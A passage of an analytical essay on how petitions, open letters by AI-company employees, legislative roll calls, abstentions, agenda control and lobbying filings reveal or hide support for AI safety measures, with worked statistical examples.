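Some people may also sign without agreeing, to please a manager or fit in with colleagues. If 10% of supporters and 1% of everyone else signed, a 4.2% overall signing rate would imply a support rate of (4.2 − 1) / (10 − 1), or about 36% instead of 42%. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Google engineer Robert O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed every signer he knew was sincere. He is well placed to judge his friends, but people often befriend those who share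 their views, and he knows only some of the 1,324 signers.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, questioned the sincerity of the executives who signed. "It is their company," he wrote. "They could just stop." Like Mike Johnson in September, he did not address the possibility that an executive would slow down only if rivals did too, which is why the petition calls for government action. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic gave the same reason in his comment: "We can't do this unless everyone does."

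### What could pin the signing probability down

The most direct method is to survey staff anonymously at one of the companies, asking whether they support the petition's exact wording and whether they signed it. If 80 of 200 randomly chosen employees support it and 10 of those 80 signed, the probability that a supporter signs is 12.5%.

The analyst can also check the survey against the public list. If 20% of Anthropic's respondents report having signed, but the share estimated from the list is about 10%, then either signers were more likely to answer or some respondents falsely reported signing. The analyst can give signers less weight to match the list, but this won't correct for silent supporters who also didn't answer the survey.

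The organisers' records would also help. A supporter must hear about the petition and then decide to sign it. If 30% of supporters heard about it in time and a third of those signed, the signing probability is 10%. The organisers may know how many people they approached. If they asked 2,000 people and 1,000 signed, at least half of those they asked support the request, which is far more informative than knowing that at least 4.2% of everyone does. But the result would apply only to the people they chose to ask, who were probably the most sympathetic.

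Signing probabilities vary enormously between letters, so a figure from one is a poor guide to another. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Sam Altman. Even if every employee agreed with it, the probability that a supporter signed was about 90%. That letter concerned the survival of their own company, everyone there knew about it, and a missing name stood out. None of these conditions held for a request to Washington about future tools. They also make each of the 2023 signatures less trustworthy, since an employee who disagreed had good reason to sign anyway.

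### What anonymous signatures add

Anonymous signers made up about 24% of the list on 28 July. It is unknown how many of them would have signed openly if they had to, so the option to sign anonymously added between 0 and 267 people, and without it the count could have been as low as 867.

Fear of their employer cannot fully explain why people signed anonymously, because many of the anonymous signers work at Anthropic, whose chief executive is near the top of the list. They may have signed before they knew that, or they may worry about online abuse, future employers or interview requests.

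Employees at Google and OpenAI could also stay anonymous when they signed "We Will Not Be Divided" earlier in 2026. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees signed the letter, which urged AI companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen such limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so signers were opposing both the Pentagon and a deal that their own employer might want.

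Signing that letter by name was probably riskier than signing a petition that OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed. Even if the two had the same proportion of anonymous signers, their supporters may not have been equally afraid. The most frightened supporters of the riskier letter may not have signed at all, because an anonymous option protects people only if they trust whoever holds the names. The anonymous share therefore measures caution only among people who signed, and can't be used to estimate how many others were too cautious to sign even anonymously.

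### How wording sets the count

The petition's wording helped it attract so many signers. The blogger thezvi thought three choices mattered most: it asked for preparation instead of immediate action, used the word "pace" rather than "pause" or "stop", and didn't spell out the worst dangers. Thezvi would have liked a stronger text but thought many of the signers would not have signed if it had used "stop".

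Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, objected to these choices. He suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make readers think of recent security failures, while signers could take it to mean machines replacing humanity. He would have preferred the petition to mention an option to stop before automated research runs out of control. When a phrase can be read in two ways, people with either reading can sign, and the list of names doesn't show which reading each signer had in mind.

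Suppose that 60% of a company's staff want tools for pacing AI, 20% want a slowdown now and 5% want a ban. If one in ten supporters of each measure signs a letter supporting it, the three letters attract 6%, 2% and 0.5% of staff respectively. The letter for tools gets three times as many signatures as the letter for a slowdown, even though staff opinions are the same in both cases.

The longer list is also worse evidence of support for a slowdown. People who want an international slowdown will usually want the tools to carry it out, but many who want the tools don't want to use them yet. A signature on a demanding letter is therefore evidence of support for a milder measure, but the reverse inference is weak.

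Earlier letters fit this pattern. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, Time reported. The statement named no measure that could go against their interests. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. None of the top executives at the leading companies signed, and the news aggregator Particle News names only one OpenAI employee who did, Leo Gao. Gao was one of 330 people from OpenAI who signed the July 2026 petition.

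Wording probably explains much of that difference, but recruitment matters too. The petition's organisers sought signatures from employees of AI companies, while the Future of Life Institute sought public figures. CBS News reported that the institute had included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to appeal to Donald Trump's supporters. OpenAI's July security incident also came between the two letters and may have changed some minds.

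A signature on a mild text can hide a strong opinion as well as a weak one. Jacob Coxon, Julie Steele and Andreas Kirsch, whose warnings in September attracted much attention, are all named in akrolsmir's July copy. Their signatures looked no different from those of colleagues who thought the current pace was fine. In their case, readers could already tell from the list that they were worried, but not how much.

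### Estimating willing signers from two letters

The overlap between the signatories of two letters can help estimate how many supporters signed neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals when they cannot catch them all. They catch, mark and release some fish, then make a second catch and check what fraction is marked. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

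The same reasoning works for signatures. Suppose that employees of some group of companies sign two letters with similar requests. The first has 900 signers, the second has 1,100, and 300 people signed both. Of the second letter's signers, 300 out of 1,100, or about 27%, had also signed the first. If that percentage holds for everyone willing to sign such letters, the first letter's 900 signers are 27% of the total, which is

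900 × 1,100 / 300 = 3,300.

The two lists contain 1,700 different people, so the estimate implies another 1,600 who were willing to sign but signed neither.

This calculation assumes that people who sign one letter are no more or less likely than others to sign the other. In practice the same people tend to sign both, because they follow the issue, know the organisers and don't mind making their support public. This makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, and because the calculation divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

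An example shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose a workforce includes 1,000 keen signers, each with a 1-in-2 chance of signing each letter. Another 4,800 people are reluctant, each with a 1-in-12 chance of signing the first letter and a 1-in-8 chance of signing the second.

| | Number willing | Signed first letter | Signed second letter | Signed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
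| Reluctant | 4,800 | 400 | 600 | 50 |
| Total | 5,800 | 900 | 1,100 | 300 |

The totals are the same as before, so the method again gives 3,300, but the true number is 5,800. It mostly counts the keen signers and misses many of the reluctant ones, who are the people an analyst most wants to find. If the analyst knew who was keen, for example from who worked on safety teams, estimating the two groups separately would give the right answer.

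The estimate can also be too high. If 75 of the 300 people who signed both letters did so anonymously, an analyst matching names would find only 225 in common and estimate 4,400. The estimate would also be too high if the letters circulated in different companies, or if people who had signed one felt they had done their part.

Applying the method to the petition and "We Will Not Be Divided" would be risky. Only employees of Google and OpenAI could plausibly have signed both, and they made up 521 of the petition's signatories on 28 July. The letters also made different requests. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons may have no interest in pacing AI research, so their absence from the petition might reflect disagreement rather than reluctance to sign. The result would be a rough count of staff willing to sign letters about AI, not of those who support either request.

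Supporters who would never sign anything will not appear on any list, no matter how many lists are compared. Even a perfect estimate of the number of willing signers is therefore a minimum for the number of supporters.

### Who is willing to be seen

If the signatures are sincere, a list gives a lower bound on the support rate. The bound of 4.2% across three companies is too low to be much use, but it can be far higher in a small group that the organisers tried hard to reach. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief science officer all signed the petition, so at least three of the five top scientists at the developers that Hendrix lists under the June draft of the FRONTIER Act support its request.

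The names on an open letter are more informative than the number of signatures. A legislator may care more about three signatures from senior staff than 300 from junior staff, and colleagues who see the names learn that they wouldn't be alone in signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed one petition because it would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. When the endorsers are organisations, an analyst can also use the names to look up who funds them, since some may take money from a company with an interest in the measure.

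A petition doesn't record opposition, so it leaves the upper bound on support at 100%. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed one, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reports, but the list of signatories doesn't show his disagreement.

Another letter from the same month, dated 24 July, defends open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Willison reports that 235 companies signed it. Their signatures are evidence about a different measure, not a count of the petition's opponents, and they come from companies rather than employees. The Next Web treats the two letters as opposing arguments, but OpenAI signed the defence of open models and also endorsed the petition. A signatory can consistently want both open models and a way to slow development in an emergency.

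Non-signers are even harder to interpret. Some may share Soares's view that the text was too weak, and others may not have heard of it in time. At first, thezvi found employees of xAI, which SpaceX owns, conspicuously missing from the list, but by 30 July Le360 named xAI among the signers' employers.

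## Votes, abstentions and bills that never reach a vote

Unlike an open letter, a vote in a legislature records opponents as well as supporters, and everyone knows how many members could have taken part. But members sometimes vote against what they privately want or don't vote at all, and most bills die before anyone votes on them.

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium (a temporary ban) on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. Loesel (2025), in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, took the margin as proof that a similar attempt in a separate bill would be "dead on arrival". But Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, pointed out that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). A deal between two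 senators had collapsed, which explains the change more plausibly than dozens of senators changing their minds about AI overnight.

### How 51 likely votes became 99

In May, the House passed the budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, by a single vote. That vote is weak evidence of how members viewed the ban, because the bill also contained a huge package of tax and spending changes. In the Senate, Republicans were using a procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, but only if its contents affect the budget. So Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition for states to receive federal money.

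The Texas Tribune (2025) reported on 27 June that four of the 53 Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, were among the provision's firmest opponents. Most of the 47 Democrats appeared ready to remove it, and another Republican, John Cornyn, was "concerned". Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* named two more Republicans with concerns, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, and noted that four Republican votes would be enough to remove the provision if every Democrat joined them.

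Blackburn's opposition was conditional. In the same week that she wrote to the Senate majority leader opposing the provision, she privately offered Cruz a shorter pause that would exempt certain state laws, Axios (2025) reported. Over the weekend the two agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for laws on child safety and on imitating performers' voices. The exemptions did not protect a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

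Blackburn withdrew on Monday. In a statement published in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the wording could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, offered an amendment to strike the whole provision. The amendment surprised some of her Republican colleagues, according to Deseret News (2025). Inside Privacy reports that Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also joined the group behind it.

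The table compares the result with the votes that an observer could have expected from these positions.

| Situation | Votes to strike |
|---|---|
| All 47 Democrats and the four firm Republican opponents | 51 |
| The same group without Blackburn, if she had kept to the deal | 50 |
| The 50 above plus Collins, Cornyn, Cramer and Scott | 54 |
| The vote on 1 July | 99 |

An amendment fails on a 50–50 tie unless the vice-president votes for it, so Blackburn's decision could have decided the outcome. Cruz said the five-year deal would have "passed easily" if she had not backed out. That seems too confident, because any one of the four Republicans in the third row could have turned a tie into a defeat. The deal might have satisfied some of them, as it briefly satisfied Blackburn. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, describes momentum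 behind the deal, while the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) says it "failed to gain traction".

Forty-four of the 52 Republicans who voted to strike the moratorium, including Cruz, do not appear among the objectors in these reports. Since 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had come out against it, some of the other 43 had probably opposed it quietly, but nobody can tell from the vote how many.

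The bounds from the first section still apply. If the Democrats and the eight Republicans who had objected were sincere, but the other 44 senators who voted to remove the provision may not have been, then at least 55 senators privately preferred to remove it. The upper bound is 100, because the one senator who voted to keep the provision may also have privately wanted it removed. That senator, North Carolina Republican Thom Tillis, opposed the whole budget bill and had just announced that he would not seek re-election, according to StateScoop. He may have liked the moratorium, or he may have preferred to leave a divisive provision in a bill he wanted to fail.

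The vote shows a majority against the ten-year text, though perhaps a narrow one. It is poor evidence about the five-year text, which the Senate never voted on.

### Why a losing side lets its members go

American politicians like to predict that a bill will "win by a little, or lose by a lot". King and Zeckhauser offer an explanation in *Congressional Vote Options* (2003). A leader who is short of votes asks reluctant members for an "if you need me" pledge, a promise to vote with the leader only if their votes would change the outcome. King and Zeckhauser compare these pledges to financial options, which give the holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something later.

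In the 1950s Leo O'Brien, a Democratic congressman from Albany, promised his vote on an oil bill to the House Speaker, Sam Rayburn, and then regretted it when newspapers found out. Rayburn told him to sit in the front row and watch the doorkeeper, who would signal if Rayburn didn't need O'Brien's vote. When O'Brien sat down, he found 13 other members waiting for the same signal. Rayburn won without O'Brien's vote.

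A leader gives a member something for a pledge and more if he uses it. Suppose a member would accept favours worth 10 for voting against her district, which she receives only if the leader needs her vote. If the chance of that is one in two, the expected value of the favours is 5. She would do equally well with 3 for making the promise and another 4 for keeping it, since 3 + ½ × 4 = 5. The favours are seldom money and more often help with a future bill or a visit to the member's district during a campaign.

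A leader calls in enough pledges to win a close vote but releases everyone when defeat is certain, because calling them in would use up favours and anger voters for no gain. A small difference in firm support can therefore produce a larger difference in the recorded vote. In a chamber of 100, a leader with 44 firm supporters and 10 pledges can win 51–49 by calling in seven pledges. With four fewer firm supporters, the leader could reach only 50, so would release all 10 pledges and lose 40–60, a drop of 11 votes.

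In 1994, Bill Clinton's chief of staff, Leon Panetta, predicted victory in a procedural vote on a crime bill, but Clinton's side lost by 15 votes. Several members who had been willing to help if needed voted no once they saw that the measure would fail.

*Congressional Vote Options* tests the idea on the votes that Congressional Quarterly, a news publisher, picked as the most important of each year from 1975 to 1998. The results suggest that narrow defeats were being turned into narrow wins. The president's side won 59.6% of the votes on which he took a position, but it won 26 of the 34 House votes decided by six or fewer, or 76.5%. In the Senate, it won by a single vote 15 times and lost by one only three times. The median margin in the House was 69 votes when the president lost and 50 when he won.

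Pledges could explain this pattern, but so could leaders refusing to hold votes they expect to lose narrowly. King and Zeckhauser accept that they cannot separate the two explanations. *Gerrymandering Roll-Calls in Congress, 1879-2000* also leaves the question open. Its results for 1961–2000 are consistent with a majority party that has a large advantage in buying such pledges, in choosing what comes to a vote, or in both.

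A House vote in June 1990 shows how members voted once the outcome was settled. They were voting on a constitutional amendment to ban burning the American flag, which most of the public favoured and many members privately disliked. It needed 288 votes from the 431 members present, so 144 noes were enough to defeat it. When the noes reached that number, 163 members had voted yes and 124 had not yet voted. Of those 124, 91 (73%) then voted yes, compared with 53% of those who had voted earlier. Democrats were more than two and a half times as likely to vote yes after the amendment had lost as before.

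The comparison shows that a member's vote can depend on the running total as well as on the proposal. It can't show how many of the 91 would have voted no if their votes had mattered, because the early and late voters were different people and the members under the most pressure were the most likely to wait.

Release can make votes more or less sincere, depending on what members wanted, which differed between O'Brien's case and the flag vote. If a member agrees with her district and pledged her vote to the leader only as a favour, release lets her vote as she thinks. If she agrees with the leader but fears her district, release lets her vote against her own view without changing the outcome. An analyst looking at a lopsided defeat has to work out which case is more common among the members who joined the winning side late.

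Republican senators faced pressure from both sides on the AI moratorium. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks had publicly backed it, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Governors and attorneys general from the senators' own states opposed it. After Blackburn left the deal, Cruz urged the whole chamber to remove the provision. A Republican who had wanted the moratorium could no longer save it, and voting to keep it would only have caused conflict with officials in their own state.

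King and Zeckhauser do not apply their theory to nearly unanimous votes, because leaders collect pledges when the result is uncertain. The moratorium's fate was uncertain until Monday night, so their reasoning about lost causes still helps. But Cruz may have had no list of pledges and simply seen that he had lost.

Republicans also had a reason to think the vote might not be final. Opponents of the moratorium had told Obsolete they feared the majority leader, John Thune, would restore it in a "wraparound amendment", a last package of the majority's priorities that usually gets a party-line vote. Thune did not restore it, but a senator who expected him to could have voted to strike the moratorium while still supporting it.

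The last reliable evidence of opinion therefore comes from before the outcome was clear. For the moratorium, that evidence is the positions of 27 June, which suggested a close vote. A campaigner planning for the next attempt at federal pre-emption would do better to assume about 51–54 opponents at the start than 99.

### Who puts a vote on the record

Cruz suggested a voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and nobody writes down names, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, which produced the 99–1 count, Axios reported. "Many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter," Cruz told the Senate, in remarks that *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes from The Hill. A voice vote would also have removed the provision, but analysts would have had no list of the 99 senators who voted to remove it.

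Most legislatures let their members choose whether to record a vote, so the votes that are recorded were selected for a reason. In *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994*, Clinton and Lapinski (2008) found that only 11.9% of the bills that became law in that period had received a recorded vote in the House. The rest passed the House with no list of who was for or against them.

Members don't request recorded votes at random, so the missing votes can bias an analyst's results as well as make them less precise. *Off the Record* examined a whole year of decisions in the European Parliament, including those without a recorded vote, to see how badly the recorded ones misrepresent the whole. It argues that the usual reasons for requesting a recorded vote are connected to what political scientists use those votes to measure, such as how often members of a party vote together.

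Suppose a party's members agree on 40 of 100 decisions. Its leaders want to display unity, so they request recorded votes on 20 of the decisions, including 16 on which members agree. In the recorded votes, the party would be united 80% of the time, twice the true rate. If a rival party chose the 20 votes to expose the same party's splits, the records could make it look more divided than it is.

Opponents of a rule might let it pass on a voice vote when it is popular and demand a roll call when they think its supporters will be embarrassed. Supporters can do the same in reverse, as Blackburn may have done. If legislators are scored on AI safety by adding up their votes, the scores therefore depend partly on who was good at choosing when to demand a roll call.

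Counting only final votes on whole bills, a common way to keep the sample clean, would exclude the Senate's vote on the moratorium, which was on an amendment. It would include the House's final vote, which was on the package that contained the moratorium. An analyst needs to find the votes in which the measure itself was at stake and check who asked for each one.

### What a missing vote can mean

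Legislators also miss recorded votes. Fortunato and Provins (2017) report in *Compensation, Opportunity, and Information* that members of the Alabama House of Representatives took no position on more than 24% of roll calls in the 1999–2000 session, compared with under 1% in Wisconsin's lower house. A gap this large suggests that much of the difference comes from how the legislatures work rather than what members think of particular bills.

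Legislators miss some votes for mundane reasons. Fortunato and Provins assume that members must be willing and able to attend, and must then work out which position to take. They therefore looked at legislators' pay, their chances to earn money elsewhere and the information available to them, using more than seven million opportunities to vote in 99 state chambers. If a legislator who farms misses a vote on AI audits because of the harvest, we can't infer his view of audits from his absence.

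Other absences are deliberate. The standard methods for placing legislators on a left-right scale, such as NOMINATE, use records of who votes with whom and treat a missed vote as carrying no information. Rosas and Shomer argued in *Models of nonresponse in legislative politics* that this assumption is not always easy to justify, and built a model that analyses abstentions and votes together. They applied it to two assemblies where earlier research suggested that abstentions were not random.

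In *No News Is News*, Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015) extended this to legislators with competing principals, such as a party leader and the voters at home, who can each reward or punish them. When the two principals want opposite things, either vote will offend one of them, so not voting becomes more attractive. The model therefore estimates both how a member would vote and how likely the member is to vote at all, and uses each estimate to correct the other.

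Suppose a member's past votes suggest a 75% chance that she favours an AI safety bill that her party's leaders want. Members who favour it skip the vote 10% of the time. Members who oppose it skip 40% of the time, because a no would annoy the leaders. If she skips the vote, the chance that she favours the bill is

0.75 × 0.10 / (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 43%.

A method that ignored the abstention would still put the chance at 75%. The abstention has turned a probable supporter into a probable opponent.

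If the leaders opposed the bill and its supporters were the ones with a reason to hide, the same abstention would suggest support. Rosas and colleagues tested their approach on simulated and real data and concluded that modelling a suspected pattern of abstention can be much better than assuming that votes are missing at random. They also warn that a model's fit to the recorded votes cannot show whether its assumptions about the missing ones are right, so an analyst has to choose those assumptions from knowledge of the legislature. Estimating the views of silent stakeholders raises the same problem, usually with worse data.

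California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that divided AI companies, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It passed both houses before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A bill in California needs a majority of all the seats, which means 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly, however many members vote. Not voting therefore hurts a bill's chances as much as voting no, but gives the bill's supporters less reason to complain.

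Comparing only ayes and noes can mislead. In an invented Assembly vote, 45 members voted aye, 15 voted no and 20 did not vote. Among those who voted, 75% were in favour, but support in the whole chamber could be anywhere from 56%, if none of the 20 supported the bill, to 81%, if all of them did. If eight of the 20 were away for unrelated reasons and divided like the members who voted, they add six supporters. If the other 12 were avoiding a public no, they add none. Private support is then 51 of 80, or 64%.

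California's published roll calls group absent members with those who were present but did not vote. An analyst can often separate them by checking votes on other bills that day. A member who voted on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047 was almost certainly present. A member who missed the whole afternoon, or who misses a fifth of all votes in an ordinary month, probably missed the vote for a reason unrelated to the bill.

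The meaning of a missing vote also depends on the running total. If a bill has 39 votes and needs 41, a member in the room who still doesn't vote is probably against it or is waiting for something in return. Once it has 45, a supporter with an anxious donor can stay out without putting the bill at risk. The time of each vote would help distinguish these cases, but a final roll call does not include it. Members' earlier committee votes on the bill are a partial substitute, unless later amendments changed what they were voting on.

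### Majorities that never get a vote

A bill gets a recorded vote only if someone who controls the schedule allows it. In the US House, committee chairs decide which bills leave their committees, and the majority party's leaders decide which of those reach the floor. Political scientists call this agenda control. One explanation for why ordinary members tolerate it is that leaders protect them by holding back bills that most of the party opposes. Leaders can also reward members who go along, for example with a seat on a better committee.

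House leaders who schedule only bills that most of their own party supports can block a measure that most of the chamber wants. Suppose that 115 of the 259 Democrats and 110 of the 173 Republicans expected in the new House privately favour a bill that combines audits of AI developers with pre-emption of state laws. That makes 225 members, seven more than a majority requires. But the other 144 Democrats oppose the bill, so Democratic leaders who followed this practice would never schedule it, and no vote would reveal the majority in favour.

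Analysts can just as easily make the opposite error of treating the absence of a vote as evidence of a hidden majority. Thousands of bills die in every Congress, most because nobody with influence cared enough about them, but any sponsor can blame the leadership. To infer a hidden majority, an analyst needs some sign of support from members who had a reason to withhold it.

A discharge petition comes close to providing a recorded vote on a bill stuck in committee. If 218 members of the House sign it, they can force the bill out of committee and towards a vote against the leaders' wishes. The names are public, and members of the majority party defy their own leaders by signing, so their signatures are unlikely to be mere politeness.

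But petitions miss many genuine supporters for the same reason. In the example, the 115 Democrats would have to rebel openly against the people who control their committee seats. If only 20 of them did and all 110 Republicans signed, the petition would have only 130 names, suggesting 30% support when the true figure is 52%. Members of the minority party can sign with little risk of angering their own leaders, and signing embarrasses the other side, so some may sign for a bill they would privately be glad to see fail.

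As in Granovetter's threshold models, a petition can also stall well short of a majority even when 218 members would each sign if the other 217 did. The 60th signer takes a risk for a petition that will probably fail, since it needs 218 signatures to bring the bill to a vote.

Cosponsorship, in which members add their names to a bill as supporters, is a much weaker test because no member has to take a position. A member can cosponsor a popular safety bill, mention it in a newsletter and count on the leaders never to bring it to a vote. Many members who would vote for a bill do not cosponsor it, because nobody asked them or they are holding out for changes. The FRONTIER Act's list of six sponsors is therefore very weak evidence of where the other 429 members stand.

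Comparing a bill's cosponsors with the signers of a petition to bring it to a vote is more useful than relying on either list. If 240 members cosponsor the bill but only 180 sign the petition, at least 60 cosponsors back it in public but are unwilling to help force a vote. They may fear their party's leaders, or they may never have wanted the bill to become law. A party's private whip count might show which, and so might a vote that the leaders unexpectedly allowed, as long as its outcome was in doubt.

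### What stopped Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House objected. This at first looks like a clear case of a hidden majority. The bill, sponsored by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

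The White House letter of 12 February 2026 went to Kirk Cullimore, the Senate's Republican majority leader. Broadband Breakfast says the administration "helped stop" the bill, and the choice of recipient is consistent with that account, since a majority leader has more influence over the schedule than anyone else. But several explanations fit the same events.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
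|---|---|
| A majority of senators wanted the bill and gave way to the White House | A private count from before 12 February with a majority in favour, and a later one without it |
| The letter changed senators' minds about the bill | Notes or messages from February in which they accept its arguments |
| Leaders kept a majority from voting | A count from after the letter that still has a majority in favour |
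| The Senate never had a majority for it | An early count that falls short |
| The session ended too soon | Similar bills, without White House opposition, that also ran out of time |

The first and third explanations both involve a hidden majority, but they call for different remedies. If leaders blocked a vote, the bill's supporters need a way to get one without the leaders' consent. But the bill would have lost if senators themselves gave way, and forcing a vote would only have recorded how each senator voted.

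The committee's unanimous vote does little to show which of these explanations is right. A committee is a small part of one chamber, and its members may have voted to move the bill along so that others could amend it. They may even have expected the Senate to stop it, in which case they could approve it without expecting it to become law. Utah's annual general session lasts only 45 days, which makes the last explanation more plausible.

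On 23 June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Any senator who gave way in February because he thought defying the White House on AI would end a Republican's career now has some reason to reconsider. But the primary does not measure how many senators wanted HB 286, and voters in one district had many other reasons to choose between the two men.

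### Comparing secret and public votes

Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how members would vote in secret. The best way to find out is to compare the same legislators' votes with and without publicity, which is possible when a chamber starts publishing votes it used to leave unpublished. Researchers call such a change a natural experiment because they can use it like an experiment even though they didn't arrange it.

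A before-and-after comparison is not enough, because members may face different bills in the second period or be closer to an election. A better design also tracks a type of vote that was public all along. Suppose members broke with their party on 20% of votes of one type when these were unpublished, and on 12% after the chamber began publishing them. Over the same period, the share on the always-public votes fell from 13% to 12%. Something other than publication probably accounts for one point of the eight-point fall, which leaves seven points as the effect of publication.

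The researchers would still need to know how members voted before, so the old votes cannot have been completely secret. They could use a video of members raising their hands, but colleagues and party leaders in the room could see those hands as well. Publishing the votes therefore makes new information available mainly to voters, journalists and campaign groups. If party loyalty still increases, one possible reason is that a public break with the party now attracts attention outside the chamber.

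A secret ballot removes both kinds of pressure at once. Voters can't punish a member for a vote they can't see, and leaders can't check whether a member kept an "if you need me" pledge. If support for an AI safety bill rose by ten points under a secret ballot, more members must have been hiding support than hiding opposition, but we couldn't tell whether they had been hiding it from their leaders, their donors or their districts. To find out, a chamber would have to conceal votes from one audience at a time. If Blackburn had agreed to a voice vote on the moratorium, it would have hidden most senators' votes from the public, but not necessarily from the colleagues standing nearby.

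## Lobbying records, consultations and money

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, people paid to lobby Congress for companies and campaign groups must file quarterly reports that name their clients, the issues and bills they worked on, and the money involved. The Act does not require them to say whether a client supported or opposed a bill, so a filing can show that a company paid for lobbying on the FRONTIER Act, but not which side the company was on.

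### What federal filings can show

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce hired 91 of them, more than any other client, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

The count is only a rough measure of attention. Tanglis and O'Grady searched House filings for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so a lobbyist who spent an afternoon on a data centre clause counts as much as one who worked on AI all year. The count omits filings that mention only "energy infrastructure", even if the work was about data centres.

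Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, and companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of them. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Their data can't show whether this is true, because the count doesn't distinguish a company lobbying for an audit rule from one lobbying against it.

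Spending figures have the same problem, because a total can combine money from opposing sides. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025 and that OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than ever in the first quarter of 2026. A July 2025 table of company positions by the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as supporting pre-emption, which would override state AI laws, and Anthropic as lobbying against it.

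### States that ask lobbyists to take a side

Some states require lobbyists to declare a position on each bill. *CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024) compiles about 13 million positions on bills in 17 state legislatures. The positions come from lobbyists' own disclosures in eight states and from records of committee hearings in eleven. Colorado is among the states in both groups.

Lobbyists who must declare a position can declare a neutral one. In Colorado, 57.5% of lobbying positions are neutral, and in Iowa, 67% are. Hall and colleagues think that some of these groups are negotiating over wording or just supplying information, and that others are hiding their true position. Only 7% of positions in testimony at Colorado hearings are neutral, but the gap doesn't prove that neutral lobbyists are hiding anything, because people with no opinion seldom testify.

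The dataset gives "support with amendments" the same numerical score as plain support, so anyone using it for an AI bill should also check the original labels.

Colorado's 2025 bill HB25-1212, "Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence", is an example of what a register of this kind can show. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill*, a copy of the state's records, has 83 entries for the bill. The table compares the number of entries with the number of organisations behind them, using each organisation's most recent position.

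| Position | Entries | Organisations | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 14 | 7 | Encode AI, Secure AI Project, Colorado AFL-CIO |
| Opposing | 41 | 10 | TechNet, Comcast, Colorado Chamber of Commerce |
| Monitoring | 27 | 9 | Google, Amazon, Apple |
| None given | 1 | 1 | Colorado Department of Law |

Opponents outnumber supporters three to one when counting lobbying entries, but only ten to seven when counting organisations. The Colorado Bankers Association alone has 14 entries, because it used several lobbyists and changed its position once.

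Leaving out the state's own law department, 7 of 26 organisations supported the bill, 10 opposed it and 9 were "monitoring" it. Support was therefore between 27% and 62%, and whether a majority was in favour depends on those nine. There is a little evidence that they leaned towards opposition. Comcast and the bankers' association both started out monitoring the bill on 14 February and were opposing it within two weeks, while none of the seven supporters had monitored it first. But two cases are very few, and both organisations may have just needed time to read the bill. That would not explain why Google was still monitoring it months later.

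This group of 26 organisations is also limited to those that paid or employed a lobbyist, so employees of AI companies could appear in it only through a union or a campaign group.

### One organisation, several positions

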